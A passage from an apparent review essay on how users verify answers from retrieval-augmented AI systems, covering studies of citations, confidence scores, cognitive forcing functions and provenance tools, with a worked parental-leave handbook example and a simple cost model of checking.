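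The time people took fits this interpretation. Theta's reasons did not significantly change it, whereas links raised the average time on wrong answers from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes. Explanations that take time and effort may be the ones people use for checking.

The tasks may also have differed. Theta's questions were about obscure facts, so people had little to compare the reasons with. A similar case gives them something to compare. If the research associate saw that a colleague with the same contract got 16 weeks, she would have a good reason to question her own 10. The results seem most likely to conflict because the studies mean different things by "explanation", but settling this would take an experiment that tested references, similar cases and reasons on the same questions.

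### What readers bring with them

The same explanation can lead one person to check an answer and another to accept it. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all from German-speaking countries, about their everyday use of ChatGPT. Many said they considered how much an error would matter, how well they knew the subject and whether the answer sounded odd. One said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%".

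Of those who used such chatbots, 38% said they always checked the answers, 51% said they checked some, and 11% said they never did. These figures are a better measure of intentions than of behavior, since some people who said they checked everything also admitted to accepting ChatGPT's summaries uncritically, and most of Theta's users never opened a link.

Prior knowledge should help people spot an error, and those who lack it have the most reason to check. But of the few people who explained why they didn't check, most seemed to know too little to see the need. One had assumed that ChatGPT was reputable.

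Ryser and colleagues recommend intuition as a quick test of plausibility, especially when checking isn't feasible, though they warn that it can mislead. The experiments justify that warning. When Theta's users saw only an answer, they had little but intuition to go on, and they accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Si and colleagues examined cases where people had rejected a correct explanation, and in 46.4% of them the reason was personal knowledge or guessing. One person accepted a false claim about a music room in Alcatraz because of a vague memory from a tour.

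Intuition doesn't help the employee with the outdated handbook, because 16 weeks and 20 weeks sound equally plausible. The stakes are a better guide to whether she should check the answer, since she knows a mistake about her leave would be serious even before she knows whether there is one.

### Seven explanations in a customer-support tool

The prototype by Reinhard and colleagues combines all three kinds of explanation. It uses GPT-4 to draft replies to a mobile phone company's customers, drawing on 191 help articles, forum posts and similar entries. Eight experienced users of generative AI thought aloud while trying it in sessions of about 45 minutes.

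| Feature | What the user sees | What participants said |
|---|---|---|
| References | Links to the sources | Useful for checking, but forum posts need a text excerpt |
| Source attribution | Phrases colored by their importance to the answer | The colors help, but labels such as "mildly important" are unclear |
| Similar cases | The closest other entries in the knowledge base | Cluttered, and sometimes not about the same problem |
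| Recommended prompts | Three related questions | Too close to the original question |
| Critical information | Details that could change the answer, such as the software version | Repetitive, and unclear whether the details affect the decision |
| Confidence score | A number from 0 to 1 | Nearly always high |
| Chain of thought | The steps from search to answer | Good structure, but too vague |

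The evaluation gives ideas for improving the design, but Reinhard and colleagues didn't measure whether any feature helps people find errors. None of the eight participants worked in customer support. Support agents who can test a fix on a phone can check it without relying on an explanation. In an earlier workshop, 13 support agents and managers found several errors in ChatGPT's replies to technical questions by trying out the suggested steps.

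The critical information feature comes closest to explaining why the answer may be wrong. It could be valuable in a handbook system, where a note that the answer depends on the type of contract would give the research associate a specific reason to recheck the answer.

Reinhard and colleagues present the confidence score as a sign of both accuracy and relevance, which is misleading because it measures only relevance. The score comes from cosine similarity, which retrievers use to pick passages by closeness in meaning. Last year's handbook would score about as high as this year's, and the score doesn't measure whether the model copied the number correctly.

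High scores are expected because the retriever selects the closest passages. One participant worried that high scores would encourage blind trust, and three suggested showing confidence only when the system was unsure. Users would then see fewer misleading scores, but the remaining ones would still measure the wrong thing. A label such as "how closely the source matches your question" would at least be accurate.

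Some participants judged confidence in their own way, by comparing the answer with the alternatives on screen. They believed the answer more when the alternatives agreed with it and suspected it when they differed. This works when the alternatives come from independent sources. In the prototype, they all come from the same 191 entries, so an outdated instruction that appears in several entries would look like confirmation.

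## Can users trace an error through the pipeline and correct it?

A system's written account of its search may not match the search it ran. Some tools avoid this problem by showing the search itself. With such a tool, the research associate who got the answer "10 weeks" could have seen that the first search returned a passage about research assistants. If she could also have rejected that passage and rerun the question, she might have gotten the right answer without reading the handbook.

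Most of these tools are for developers, who have many test questions with known answers and want the system to get fewer of them wrong. The research associate has one question, doesn't know the answer and can't change the retriever.

### Tools for developers

*RAGVIZ* (Wang, He and Xiong, 2024) describes a tool that colors the words of each retrieved document by how much attention the model gave them while writing a phrase the user selects. Users can also switch documents off and compare the answers. In one example, the model answered that Everest is the world's tallest mountain but added that Mount McKinley might be taller if measured from its base. Switching off one of the two documents removed the claim about Mount McKinley.

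Wang and colleagues suggest that when the model attends strongly to one document while making an error, the error probably came from that document, and that otherwise it may have come from the model's memory. They acknowledge that this assumes attention reflects influence, which needs more research. Switching a document off tests its influence more directly. The tool took a median of 5.4 seconds per question, but they didn't test it with users.

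*RAGTrace* displays the corpus as a map of passages, groups test questions by suspected type of failure, and shows how the ranking of passages changes with the search settings. It also links parts of the answer to the passages behind them. Its 11 participants each chose three questions, looked for faults and tried to fix them. On average, they rated their satisfaction at 6.18 out of 7 and their own success at 16.7 out of 20. Because participants had set their own goals, nobody else checked the fixes. The ratings therefore don't show whether the answers improved.

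*RAGExplorer* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lets developers compare whole pipelines. When a developer changes a component, a flow diagram shows how many questions move from one outcome to another, for example from "correct" to "evidence found but ranked too low". The developer can then remove a passage retrieved for a single question and regenerate the answer. In one case study, pipelines with the largest retrieval models answered 55% of questions correctly and those with much smaller ones 59%, although an expert had expected the largest to do best. The diagram showed that with the larger models, the evidence more often failed to reach the generator, or reached it and went unused.

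Four experts rated the flow diagram 4.75 out of 5 for tracing differences to types of failure. But one expert found the names of the failure types confusing, and an employee would probably find them even more confusing.

Two of these tools also depend on information that ordinary users lack. Tian and colleagues' tool needs a reference answer and its supporting sentences to identify the failed stage, much like other automatic diagnosis methods. *RAGTrace* finds its reference passages by searching for the question together with the right answer, or relies on a standard that users supply.

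### Three layers to check

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) is a tool for food scientists who know their subject but not the software. It retrieves from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between two things, such as "oat bran contains linoleic acid". Programs often extract these links from documents. The system finds the links relevant to a question and gives them to the language model instead of passages.

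The graph, FoodAtlas, draws on more than 155,000 scientific papers. It links foods to the chemicals they contain, and chemicals to the diseases they are positively or negatively correlated with. It has no direct links between foods and diseases, so every answer about a food and a disease combines at least two facts.

A language model first rewrites the user's question to suit the graph. For example, "Is there evidence that honey helps with cough?" might become "Which chemicals in honey are negatively correlated with cough?" The model then splits the rewritten question into four to six subquestions. For each subquestion that goes to the graph, the system matches every food, chemical or disease name to the entry with the most similar spelling, however poor the match. A language model answers the other subquestions without retrieval. A final step combines the results into one answer.

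An error can enter at any of three layers:

| Layer | What the user has to ask | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Do the retrieved facts support it? | The answer mentions honey, but none of the retrieved facts do |
| Retrieval | Did the system look up the right things? | The user asked about heart disease, and the system looked up pulmonary heart disease |
| Stored facts | Are the facts in the graph correct? | The graph lists ozone as something pineapple contains |

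A user who checks only the answer can miss errors in the stored facts. El Amrani and Galárraga (2026), in *GraphRAGProv*, traced answers from a knowledge graph back to the source text in 400 test cases, and found errors in the extracted facts and in the queries even where the final answer was correct. Such errors may still make later answers wrong.

### How people checked with a plain interface

Before designing their tool, Lee and colleagues watched five graduate students, two from food science and three from computer science, use a plain version with a chat window beside two tables. One table showed how the system had matched names to the graph, and the other listed the retrieved facts. The students thought aloud as they answered questions such as "What food is bad for edema?"

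The researchers had deliberately made the system sometimes pick the second or third closest match for a name, swap positive and negative correlations, generate redundant subquestions and match results to the wrong subquestions. The tables still showed the actual matches and facts, so a careful reader could have noticed many of the discrepancies.

The students tended to read the answer first and then search the tables for rows that agreed with it. One checked "a couple of strings of information" and concluded that the answer "looked right". Another skipped checking when the answer matched their expectations, and a third accepted answers that "looked generic enough". Some wrongly assumed that rows near the top, or names that appeared often, were more important.

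This way of checking is bad at finding missing information. When someone asked why spinach is good for gout, the system recognized gout but not spinach. The only sign was a missing row for spinach, which a reader looking for agreement would easily overlook.

The planted errors appeared at random, and Lee and colleagues don't report how many the students caught, so the study describes habits but doesn't measure error detection. The researchers had warned the students that answers might contain errors. People in ordinary use probably check even less.

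### Making people stop and think

Lee and colleagues responded with a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick judgment at the moment of decision and makes the person think. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to avoid settling on a diagnosis too soon. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

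In their experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The forcing designs made people click to see the suggestion, decide for themselves first, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

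| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct choices when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people who used them still did much worse when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. Accuracy over all meals hardly changed, so the improvement when the AI was wrong must have been offset by slightly worse choices when it was right. Working back from the averages gives an accuracy of roughly 67% on the meals where the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. As with other warnings, the designs may have reduced overreliance partly by increasing underreliance.

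People also found the forcing designs more complex. Buçinca and colleagues report that the designs mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort, but the size of this difference depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, correct choices of the ingredient to remove rose from 8% to 29% among those people and from 9% to 26% among the others. The groups differed more clearly in how often they got both choices right, which improved significantly only among people who enjoy mental effort.

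VArify uses the delay before an answer to show users evidence, whereas a 30-second wait only gives them time to think. The user sees a few bullet points summarizing the facts retrieved from the graph, next to a diagram that links diseases, chemicals and foods. To see the answer, she has to tick a box confirming that she has reviewed this material and checked it for errors.

She can tick the box without looking. A language model writes the summary and can leave out or distort what the system retrieved, and Lee and colleagues warn that users may come to rely on the summary as they did on the answer. The summary also covers only facts from the graph, so anything a language model supplied from memory first appears in the answer.

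### Pineapple, ozone and heart disease

Lee and colleagues illustrate the tool with an imaginary researcher, Alice, who asks which foods are recommended for patients with heart disease. The summary links pineapple and banana to more heart disease and mentions no beneficial foods. Alice knows enough to doubt both points, and the answer doesn't resolve her doubts. She investigates as follows:

1. She clicks on pineapple in the answer, which takes her to its place in the diagram. According to the graph, pineapple contains ozone, and ozone is positively correlated with pulmonary heart disease.
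2. She knows that food processors use ozone but that foods don't normally contain it, so she opens the source. The sentence there says that the pineapple was "treated with ozone". The program that built the graph apparently recorded a treatment as an ingredient, so she removes pineapple from the evidence.
3. She opens the list of subquestions to find out why there are no beneficial foods. The one that asks for them returned nothing, because the system had matched "heart disease" to "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition.
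4. She picks "heart diseases" from the other candidates, deletes three subquestions that are redundant or irrelevant, and presses "Requery With Changes".

The new answer includes foods that contain curcumin and ellagic acid, which are negatively correlated with heart diseases.

These repairs affect only Alice's question. The graph still lists ozone as something pineapple contains, and the next person who asks may get the same bad advice. A company could collect such corrections and fix the underlying data, but someone would have to check them first, because users make mistakes too.

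Editing also makes it easier for users to get the answer they want. Alice had a good reason to remove pineapple, but an employee who believes she is entitled to 20 weeks of leave could just as easily delete the passage that gives 16. Lee and colleagues note that a wrong edit can carry over into the new answer and reinforce what the user already believed. The system doesn't check the new answer against the edit.

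### What six food scientists did

Lee and colleagues then had five food-science graduate students and a senior researcher try the tool without planted errors. In sessions of about an hour, each participant assessed claims about spinach and gout, honey and diabetes, and foods for heart disease.

One participant made the same correction as Alice. After noticing how few results there were for heart disease, they found that it had been matched to "pulmonary heart disease", changed the match and reran the query. They said the new material made much more sense. The same participant doubted that blueberries contain curcumin. The source described an experiment in which researchers injected curcumin into the berries. This error could also affect Alice's corrected answer, which recommends foods because they contain curcumin.

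Another participant noticed that honey appeared in the answer but not in the diagram, and thought it came from the model's memory. Two thought the graph had too few foods for heart disease. They also pointed out that it doesn't record doses or concentrations, without which a link between a chemical and a disease is little help in deciding what to eat.

Reactions to the delayed answer were mixed. One person looked through the diagram for answers before ticking the box, as the designers had hoped. Another found the delay confusing because the summary didn't seem related to the question, and two people sometimes overlooked the box.

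On 7-point scales, participants gave a median rating of 5.5 for how much they tried to verify the answers and 5 for how well they were able to. These ratings are self-reports, and there was no comparison group. Lee and colleagues say they haven't shown that verification improves or overreliance falls, and they recommend a controlled experiment with planted errors. The study does show that a person without technical training can trace a bad answer to a wrong match and fix it, at least if they know the subject well.

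### What neither the search nor the user supplies

Most of these discoveries began with something the participant already knew. Lee and colleagues describe the resulting limit by asking whether the system retrieved a piece of information and whether the user is familiar with it. In the handbook system, the four combinations might look like this:

| | The system retrieved it | The system didn't retrieve it |
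|---|---|---|
| **The employee knows about it** | She can compare the passage with what she knows | She notices that something is missing and can look for the reason |
| **The employee doesn't know about it** | She can read the passage and judge it | Nothing on the screen suggests that anything is missing |

If the answer came from the outdated handbook, an employee who doesn't know about the new edition could inspect every subquestion, match and passage without finding an error. If a colleague had mentioned the new edition, she would have a reason to look for it. The tool is therefore more useful to experienced employees than to new ones, who need it more.

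A system can reduce the problem by also showing some of what it left out. *FootprintRAG* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this for researchers reviewing scientific literature. Before the system writes a summary, users can discard weak passages and add others, including ones the reranker dropped and related ones the search never returned. In the paper's preliminary interviews, eight experts found citations useful but insufficient, partly because citations don't show what the system excluded.

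Liu and colleagues report that their tool helped users find evidence they might otherwise have overlooked. An employee could benefit in the same way if the new edition were in the corpus but ranked too low. But a list of extra passages can't include the edition if nobody has added it to the corpus.

### Law students adjust the search

Users could also learn how retrieval fails by operating it themselves. Koghee (2026), in *Hands-on Retrieval Insight and Trust in Legal AI*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, had ten law students do this with a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. The students tried to bring the passage that answered a question to the top of the results. They could change two settings: the lowest score at which a passage still appears, and the weight given to similar meaning as opposed to matching words. By default, the score is

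score = 0.7 × word similarity + 0.3 × meaning similarity.

Suppose an employee asks, "How long can I stay at home with my new baby?" The passage on sick leave mentions staying at home, so it might score 0.5 for words and 0.3 for meaning. The passage on parental leave might score 0.2 and 0.8. By default, sick leave ranks first, with 0.44 to 0.38. If she raises the weight for meaning to 0.6 and lowers the one for words to 0.4, parental leave ranks first, with 0.56 to 0.38.

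In the thesis, one question needed no adjustment, one needed some experimenting, and no setting brought the right passage to the top for an example question. Afterwards, the students' average rating of their own understanding rose from 2.47 to 3.50 out of 5 (p = 0.008). Their ratings of the system's accuracy and their overall trust didn't change significantly. Nine of the ten students said the exercise had made them more cautious about such systems. One student found the settings confusing.

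Koghee interprets this as better-calibrated trust, but the students never had to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the results show only that they felt more cautious. There was no control group, and the exercise was designed to show that retrieval can fail. The students were also wary from the start, rating their willingness to use an answer without checking it at 1.4 out of 5 before the exercise and 1.6 after.

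The exercise may teach people that searches fail, but adjusting these settings is a poor way to correct a real answer. The employee would have to know that the parental leave passage was right before she could tell which way to move the weight. A wrong match is easier to correct, because the research associate knows she isn't a research assistant, even though she doesn't know how many weeks she gets.

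## When does added detail become too much?

Tools that show the whole search let users check more, but the extra detail takes time to read. An employee who asks the handbook system several questions a day won't study a diagram for each one. Extra detail is worth showing if it improves her checks enough to justify the added time.

### A simple model of checking

The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a user checks an answer when

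p × q × L > c,

where

- p is the chance that the answer is wrong
- q is the chance that checking reveals the error, if there is one
- L is the loss from an error she doesn't catch, in minutes of her time
- c is the cost of checking, also in minutes.

If p is 5%, q is 80% and L is 20 minutes, a check saves her 0.05 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.8 minutes on average. If the check takes 2 minutes, she is better off accepting the answer. If a flag raises p to 35%, the check saves 5.6 minutes on average, so she is better off making it.

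Whether an answer is worth checking depends on the stakes as well as the flag. With p at 5%, checking is worthwhile if a mistake would waste more than 50 minutes, so someone planning months of parental leave should check even an unflagged answer. However high the stakes, though, a check is pointless if it can't reveal the error. If the handbook is out of date, rereading the cited page can't reveal that, but calling personnel can.

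Detail can raise both q and c. The next table assumes a flagged answer, with p at 35% and L at 20 minutes.

| What the interface shows | q | Average saving, in minutes | c, in minutes | Net gain, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A link to the whole handbook | 60% | 4.2 | 4 | 0.2 |
| The relevant passage, highlighted | 80% | 5.6 | 1 | 4.6 |
| The passage, a table of claims and the search history | 90% | 6.3 | 6 | 0.3 |

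Users can check an answer faster and more reliably with the highlighted passage than with the bare link. Adding the claims and the search history would expose a few more errors, but reading them takes another 5 minutes, and catching those errors would save only another 0.7 minutes. Even detail that exposed every error could save only 1.4 minutes more than the passage already does.

People decide whether to check an answer based on how likely they think it is to be wrong. A convincing paragraph of reasons can lower that estimate without changing the true chance of error, so a user may skip a check that she needed.

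### Do costs explain overreliance?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, similarly argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the ease of accepting the AI's answer. They tested this on 731 people in five studies with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one of them. Some people also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

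- **Difficulty.** The drawn path made no clear difference in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares, but it reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 × 50.
- **Format.** Some people got the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") instead. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the drawing, and about as many as people who got no explanation.
- **Visibility of the mistake.** When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.
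- **Reward.** People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

The comparison of formats is the most useful for designers. The directions held the same information as the drawing, but the extra work of using them removed the benefit. Vasconcelos and colleagues also suggest that cognitive forcing functions, such as a compulsory wait, work by making it take more effort to accept an answer without thinking.

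These explanations were unusual because a wrong answer always came with a visible mistake. A language model's explanation for a wrong answer often contains no such obvious mistake. Solving mazes also carries low stakes, and some participants enjoyed it.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that explanations improve decisions only as far as they let people verify the AI's answer. They list 29 decision tasks from published experiments. In eight of them, people and AI together did better than either alone, but in three of those eight, the AI's answer and a confidence score had the same effect without an explanation. Of all 29 tasks, Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification only in the other five. This fits their argument, but they classified the explanations after the results were known, and what counts as allowing verification is partly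 a matter of opinion.

They expect explanations to help with simple factual questions, among other cases. For example, a sentence saying that Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to settle where he was born if the source, unlike the outdated handbook, can be trusted.

Fok and Weld also describe a harder maze question, in which the user must decide which of three exits is nearest. They predict that showing a path to one exit won't help much, because the user needs to see the paths to all three. Similarly, a passage that gives temporary staff 10 weeks is of little use to the research associate until she has also seen which rule covers her. She needs more detail than someone who asks when the company was founded.

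Their paper also questions how researchers count overreliance. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, relying on the AI is sensible even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. Most experiments would still count that as overreliance, because they judge each decision by its outcome. By the same reasoning, the employee who skips a 2-minute check to save an expected 0.8 minutes has made a good decision, even if the answer was wrong.

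### Splitting answers and papers into claims

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tested a much more detailed display than ordinary citations. Their tool, also called PaperTrail, answers researchers' questions about scientific papers and shows how the answer relates to them:

1. Before anyone asks a question, Gemini 2.5 Pro extracts the claims from every paragraph of the papers. A program then attaches sentences of similar meaning to each claim as evidence.
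2. When the chatbot has written an answer, Gemini splits that into claims and evidence too.
3. Gemini selects the paper claims that are relevant to the question and matches them with those in the answer. Teal cards show the paper claims that the answer includes, and red cards show those it omits. A bar shows how many of the relevant claims made it into the answer.

The program also flags evidence in the answer that doesn't closely resemble anything in the selected evidence from the papers.

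Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA each used PaperTrail for one task and an ordinary citation interface for another. In the ordinary interface, clicking a highlighted sentence showed its source text. Both tasks drew on four papers about exploring and settling Mars, which the participants didn't know well. In the first task, they edited a 300-word draft by Gemini that compared the papers, and in the second, a draft that defended one of the papers against likely criticism. They could question the chatbot as they worked, and the suggested time was about 20 minutes per task.

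| Measure (average) | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.53 |
| Workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | 0.84 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.03 |
| Clicks on source features | 8.3 | 12.5 | 0.14 |
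| Questions to the chatbot | 3.7 | 4.1 | 0.44 |

PaperTrail lowered trust, but people didn't edit the draft any more than they did with ordinary citations. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute the lack of extra editing mainly to time pressure and clutter. More than half of the participants mentioned the time limit, and one said it made them depend on the AI more and check less. The system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question, which another participant called "excruciatingly slow". On a laptop, the nested windows sometimes showed only a line or two of text at once.

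The clutter explanation fits the drop in usability but not the workload scores, which were nearly identical. Perhaps people kept their workload steady by ignoring much of the extra detail. Average clicks rose, but they varied so much between people that the rise could be due to chance.

Low stakes may explain this as much as clutter does. The participants were unpaid volunteers, and nobody was going to publish the texts. One participant doubted that everything the chatbot wrote was accurate but "figured it was close enough to complete the task at hand". In the model above, L was close to zero for these people, so even a quick check wasn't worth their time. An employee whose income depends on the answer might use the same display differently.

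The measure of editing is also crude. It counts the words that a participant added, deleted or replaced, leaving out common words such as "the", and divides by the length of the longer text. The similarity score is 1 minus the result. Suppose a draft has 150 words, not counting the common ones, and a participant corrects "10 weeks" to "16 weeks". She has fixed the error that mattered, but the score is 1 − 1/150 = 0.993, almost the same as the score of 1 for an unedited draft. Another participant could rewrite half the draft for style, leave the error in and score about 0.5.

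Martin-Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that nobody assessed the quality of the edited texts. The experiment therefore shows that PaperTrail didn't make people rewrite noticeably more, but not whether they corrected more errors.

### Was the lower trust warranted?

A drop in trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the answers too much. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the chatbot's answers were, so readers can't tell whether a trust level of 3.68 or 4.22 better matched that accuracy. Several features of PaperTrail could have lowered trust in good answers as well as bad ones.

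An answer of a few paragraphs can't include every relevant claim from four papers of 11 to 16 pages each, so even an excellent summary would come with red cards. A reader could easily take red to mean that something was wrong.

PaperTrail may also flag a faithful statement as unsupported because it missed the supporting claim in the paper. In tests on two existing collections, its extraction method found 62% and 88% of the reference claims. The lower figure may partly reflect errors in that collection, which another language model had written. Martin-Boyle and colleagues accept that users can't easily tell missed claims from real errors in the answer, and suggest that this may be one reason why people's behavior didn't change.

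People may also have trusted the language model less with PaperTrail partly because they disliked the interface. PaperTrail scored lower on usability, and with both interfaces, people who found the system more usable also trusted the model more (correlations of 0.73 and 0.74), even though the trust questions were only about the model.

To find out whether the caution was justified, researchers would have to check whether PaperTrail lowers trust in faulty answers more than in sound ones.

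### Four places to put the sources

The amount of detail can stay the same while its position on the screen changes. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, had 372 American adults use a chatbot with web search to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care. Everyone had to ask the chatbot at least four questions and cite at least four sources. The title, website and a snippet of each source appeared in one of four places:

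- in a list that stayed hidden until the user clicked a button (the collapsible list)
- on a card that popped up when the user pointed at a citation (the hover card)
- in a full list below each answer (the footer)
- on cards beside the answer, level with the citations (the aligned sidebar)

GPT-5.1 scored the essays on six critical thinking skills, such as combining several sources and judging the strength of evidence. He and Liu then looked at how the scores varied with the number of citations the chatbot had shown. The sidebar held up best. Compared with the collapsible list, its estimated effect on the overall score was

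−0.36 + 0.02 × (number of citations).

By this formula, the sidebar did worse than the list with fewer than about 18 citations and better with more. Participants saw about 26 citations on average over the whole conversation. The threshold is approximate because the published coefficients are rounded.

When there were few citations, people rated the sources as less useful in the sidebar than in the collapsible list. The estimated usefulness ratings for the two layouts became equal only at about 35 citations. Between about 18 and 35 citations, the sidebar therefore seems to have been associated with better essays even though people found it less useful. Ratings of trust and transparency didn't differ significantly between layouts.

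Hover cards made it easy to look at a source and carry on. After adding a citation, people with hover cards went straight back to writing 39% of the time, while people with the sidebar or the footer more often looked at other sources next. But workload ratings for hover cards rose with the number of sources. This is plausible because a card shows one source at a time, so the user has to remember the others.

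He and Liu assigned the layouts at random but not the number of citations, which depended on what people asked and how long they kept asking. The essay scores therefore don't prove that giving sidebar users more sources would improve their essays. The evidence that extra citations lower the scores of people who use the other layouts is also weak. With the collapsible list, the overall score fell by 0.01 per citation, which could be chance.

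He and Liu cite work in which this kind of automatic scoring was about as reliable as human experts. But GPT-5.1 scored only the finished essays, which averaged 119 to 135 words. A well-argued essay can repeat a false claim from the chatbot, and nobody tested whether any layout helped people notice such claims.

### When visible workings hide an error

An older study found that more detail can make a large mistake harder to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some people also saw how the model added up the price from features such as floor area and number of bathrooms.

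The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Seeing the calculation could have alerted people to the error, but those who saw it stayed closer to the inflated price, on average, than those who saw only the prediction. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with lower prices.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. Two later experiments support this:

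- When people had to estimate every price before they saw the model, those who then saw its workings corrected the mistake better than similar groups had in the earlier experiments.
- When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the workings essentially disappeared.

The result is more relevant to displays of similarity scores, attention or search settings than to displays of retrieved passages, because a passage, unlike a price formula, can contain the right answer. A research associate trying to interpret such numbers may overlook the remark that excludes her from the 10-week rule. A possible remedy, similar to the short note about the unusual apartment, is to put that remark in plain view and leave out most of the numbers.

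### Showing detail on request

Many designers show a brief answer first and let users open the rest. This reduces clutter, but users may never open details they need.

Suppose, as in the example at the start of this section, that the employee gets 200 answers, 10 of them wrong. The system flags 20 answers, and 7 of those are wrong, so a flagged answer has a 35% chance of being wrong. The other 3 errors are among the 180 unflagged answers.

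If every answer came with a table of claims that took a minute to read, she would spend 180 minutes on the unflagged answers. At a q of 80%, she would catch 2.4 of the 3 errors on average, which would save only 48 minutes. It is clearly better to keep the table closed unless an answer is flagged, even though some errors get through. But a line giving the handbook's edition and date might take five seconds to read, or 15 minutes over the 180 answers. It would be worth showing every time even if it exposed only half as many errors as the table.

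In the experiment by He and Liu, people left most sources unopened.

| Layout | Average number of times a participant opened a source | Average total reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| Footer | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Aligned sidebar | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

People with hover cards cited 5.4 sources on average but opened a source only 1.2 times, so they must have cited most of their sources without opening them. The collapsible list hid the most information, yet its users opened sources most often, probably because a preview gives people enough to feel informed, while those without one have to click to learn anything. A preview therefore helps if it contains the sentence that settles the question, but may discourage checking if it shows only a title and a vague snippet.

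The larger problem with detail on request is that users must suspect something is wrong before they ask for it. An employee who sees a fluent answer of "16 weeks" from last year's handbook has no reason to click. Anything that should make her suspicious should therefore be visible from the start, such as a flag, the date of the edition, an exception to the rule, or a notice that the search found nothing on parental leave. The full passage, the list of subquestions and the rejected passages can be hidden until she clicks, because she needs them only once she is suspicious.

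Users' preferences are a poor guide to how much detail to show. The annotators who tested highlights for Kamei and colleagues ranked the richer displays as more useful, although adding explanations did not measurably improve accuracy. By contrast, people in He and Liu's sidebar study rated the sidebar less useful even at citation counts where their essays scored better.

People found PaperTrail cluttered even though it left some detail for them to open. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest adapting the display to the question, with plain source links for straightforward questions and the full set of claims for complex or disputed ones. A program can judge complexity more easily than stakes, but a simple question can have high stakes. For example, a wrong answer to "How many weeks of parental leave do I get?" could cost an employee a month's pay. A company could instead list the subjects on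 which mistakes are expensive, such as leave, pay and dismissal, and have the system automatically open the relevant passage for questions about them.
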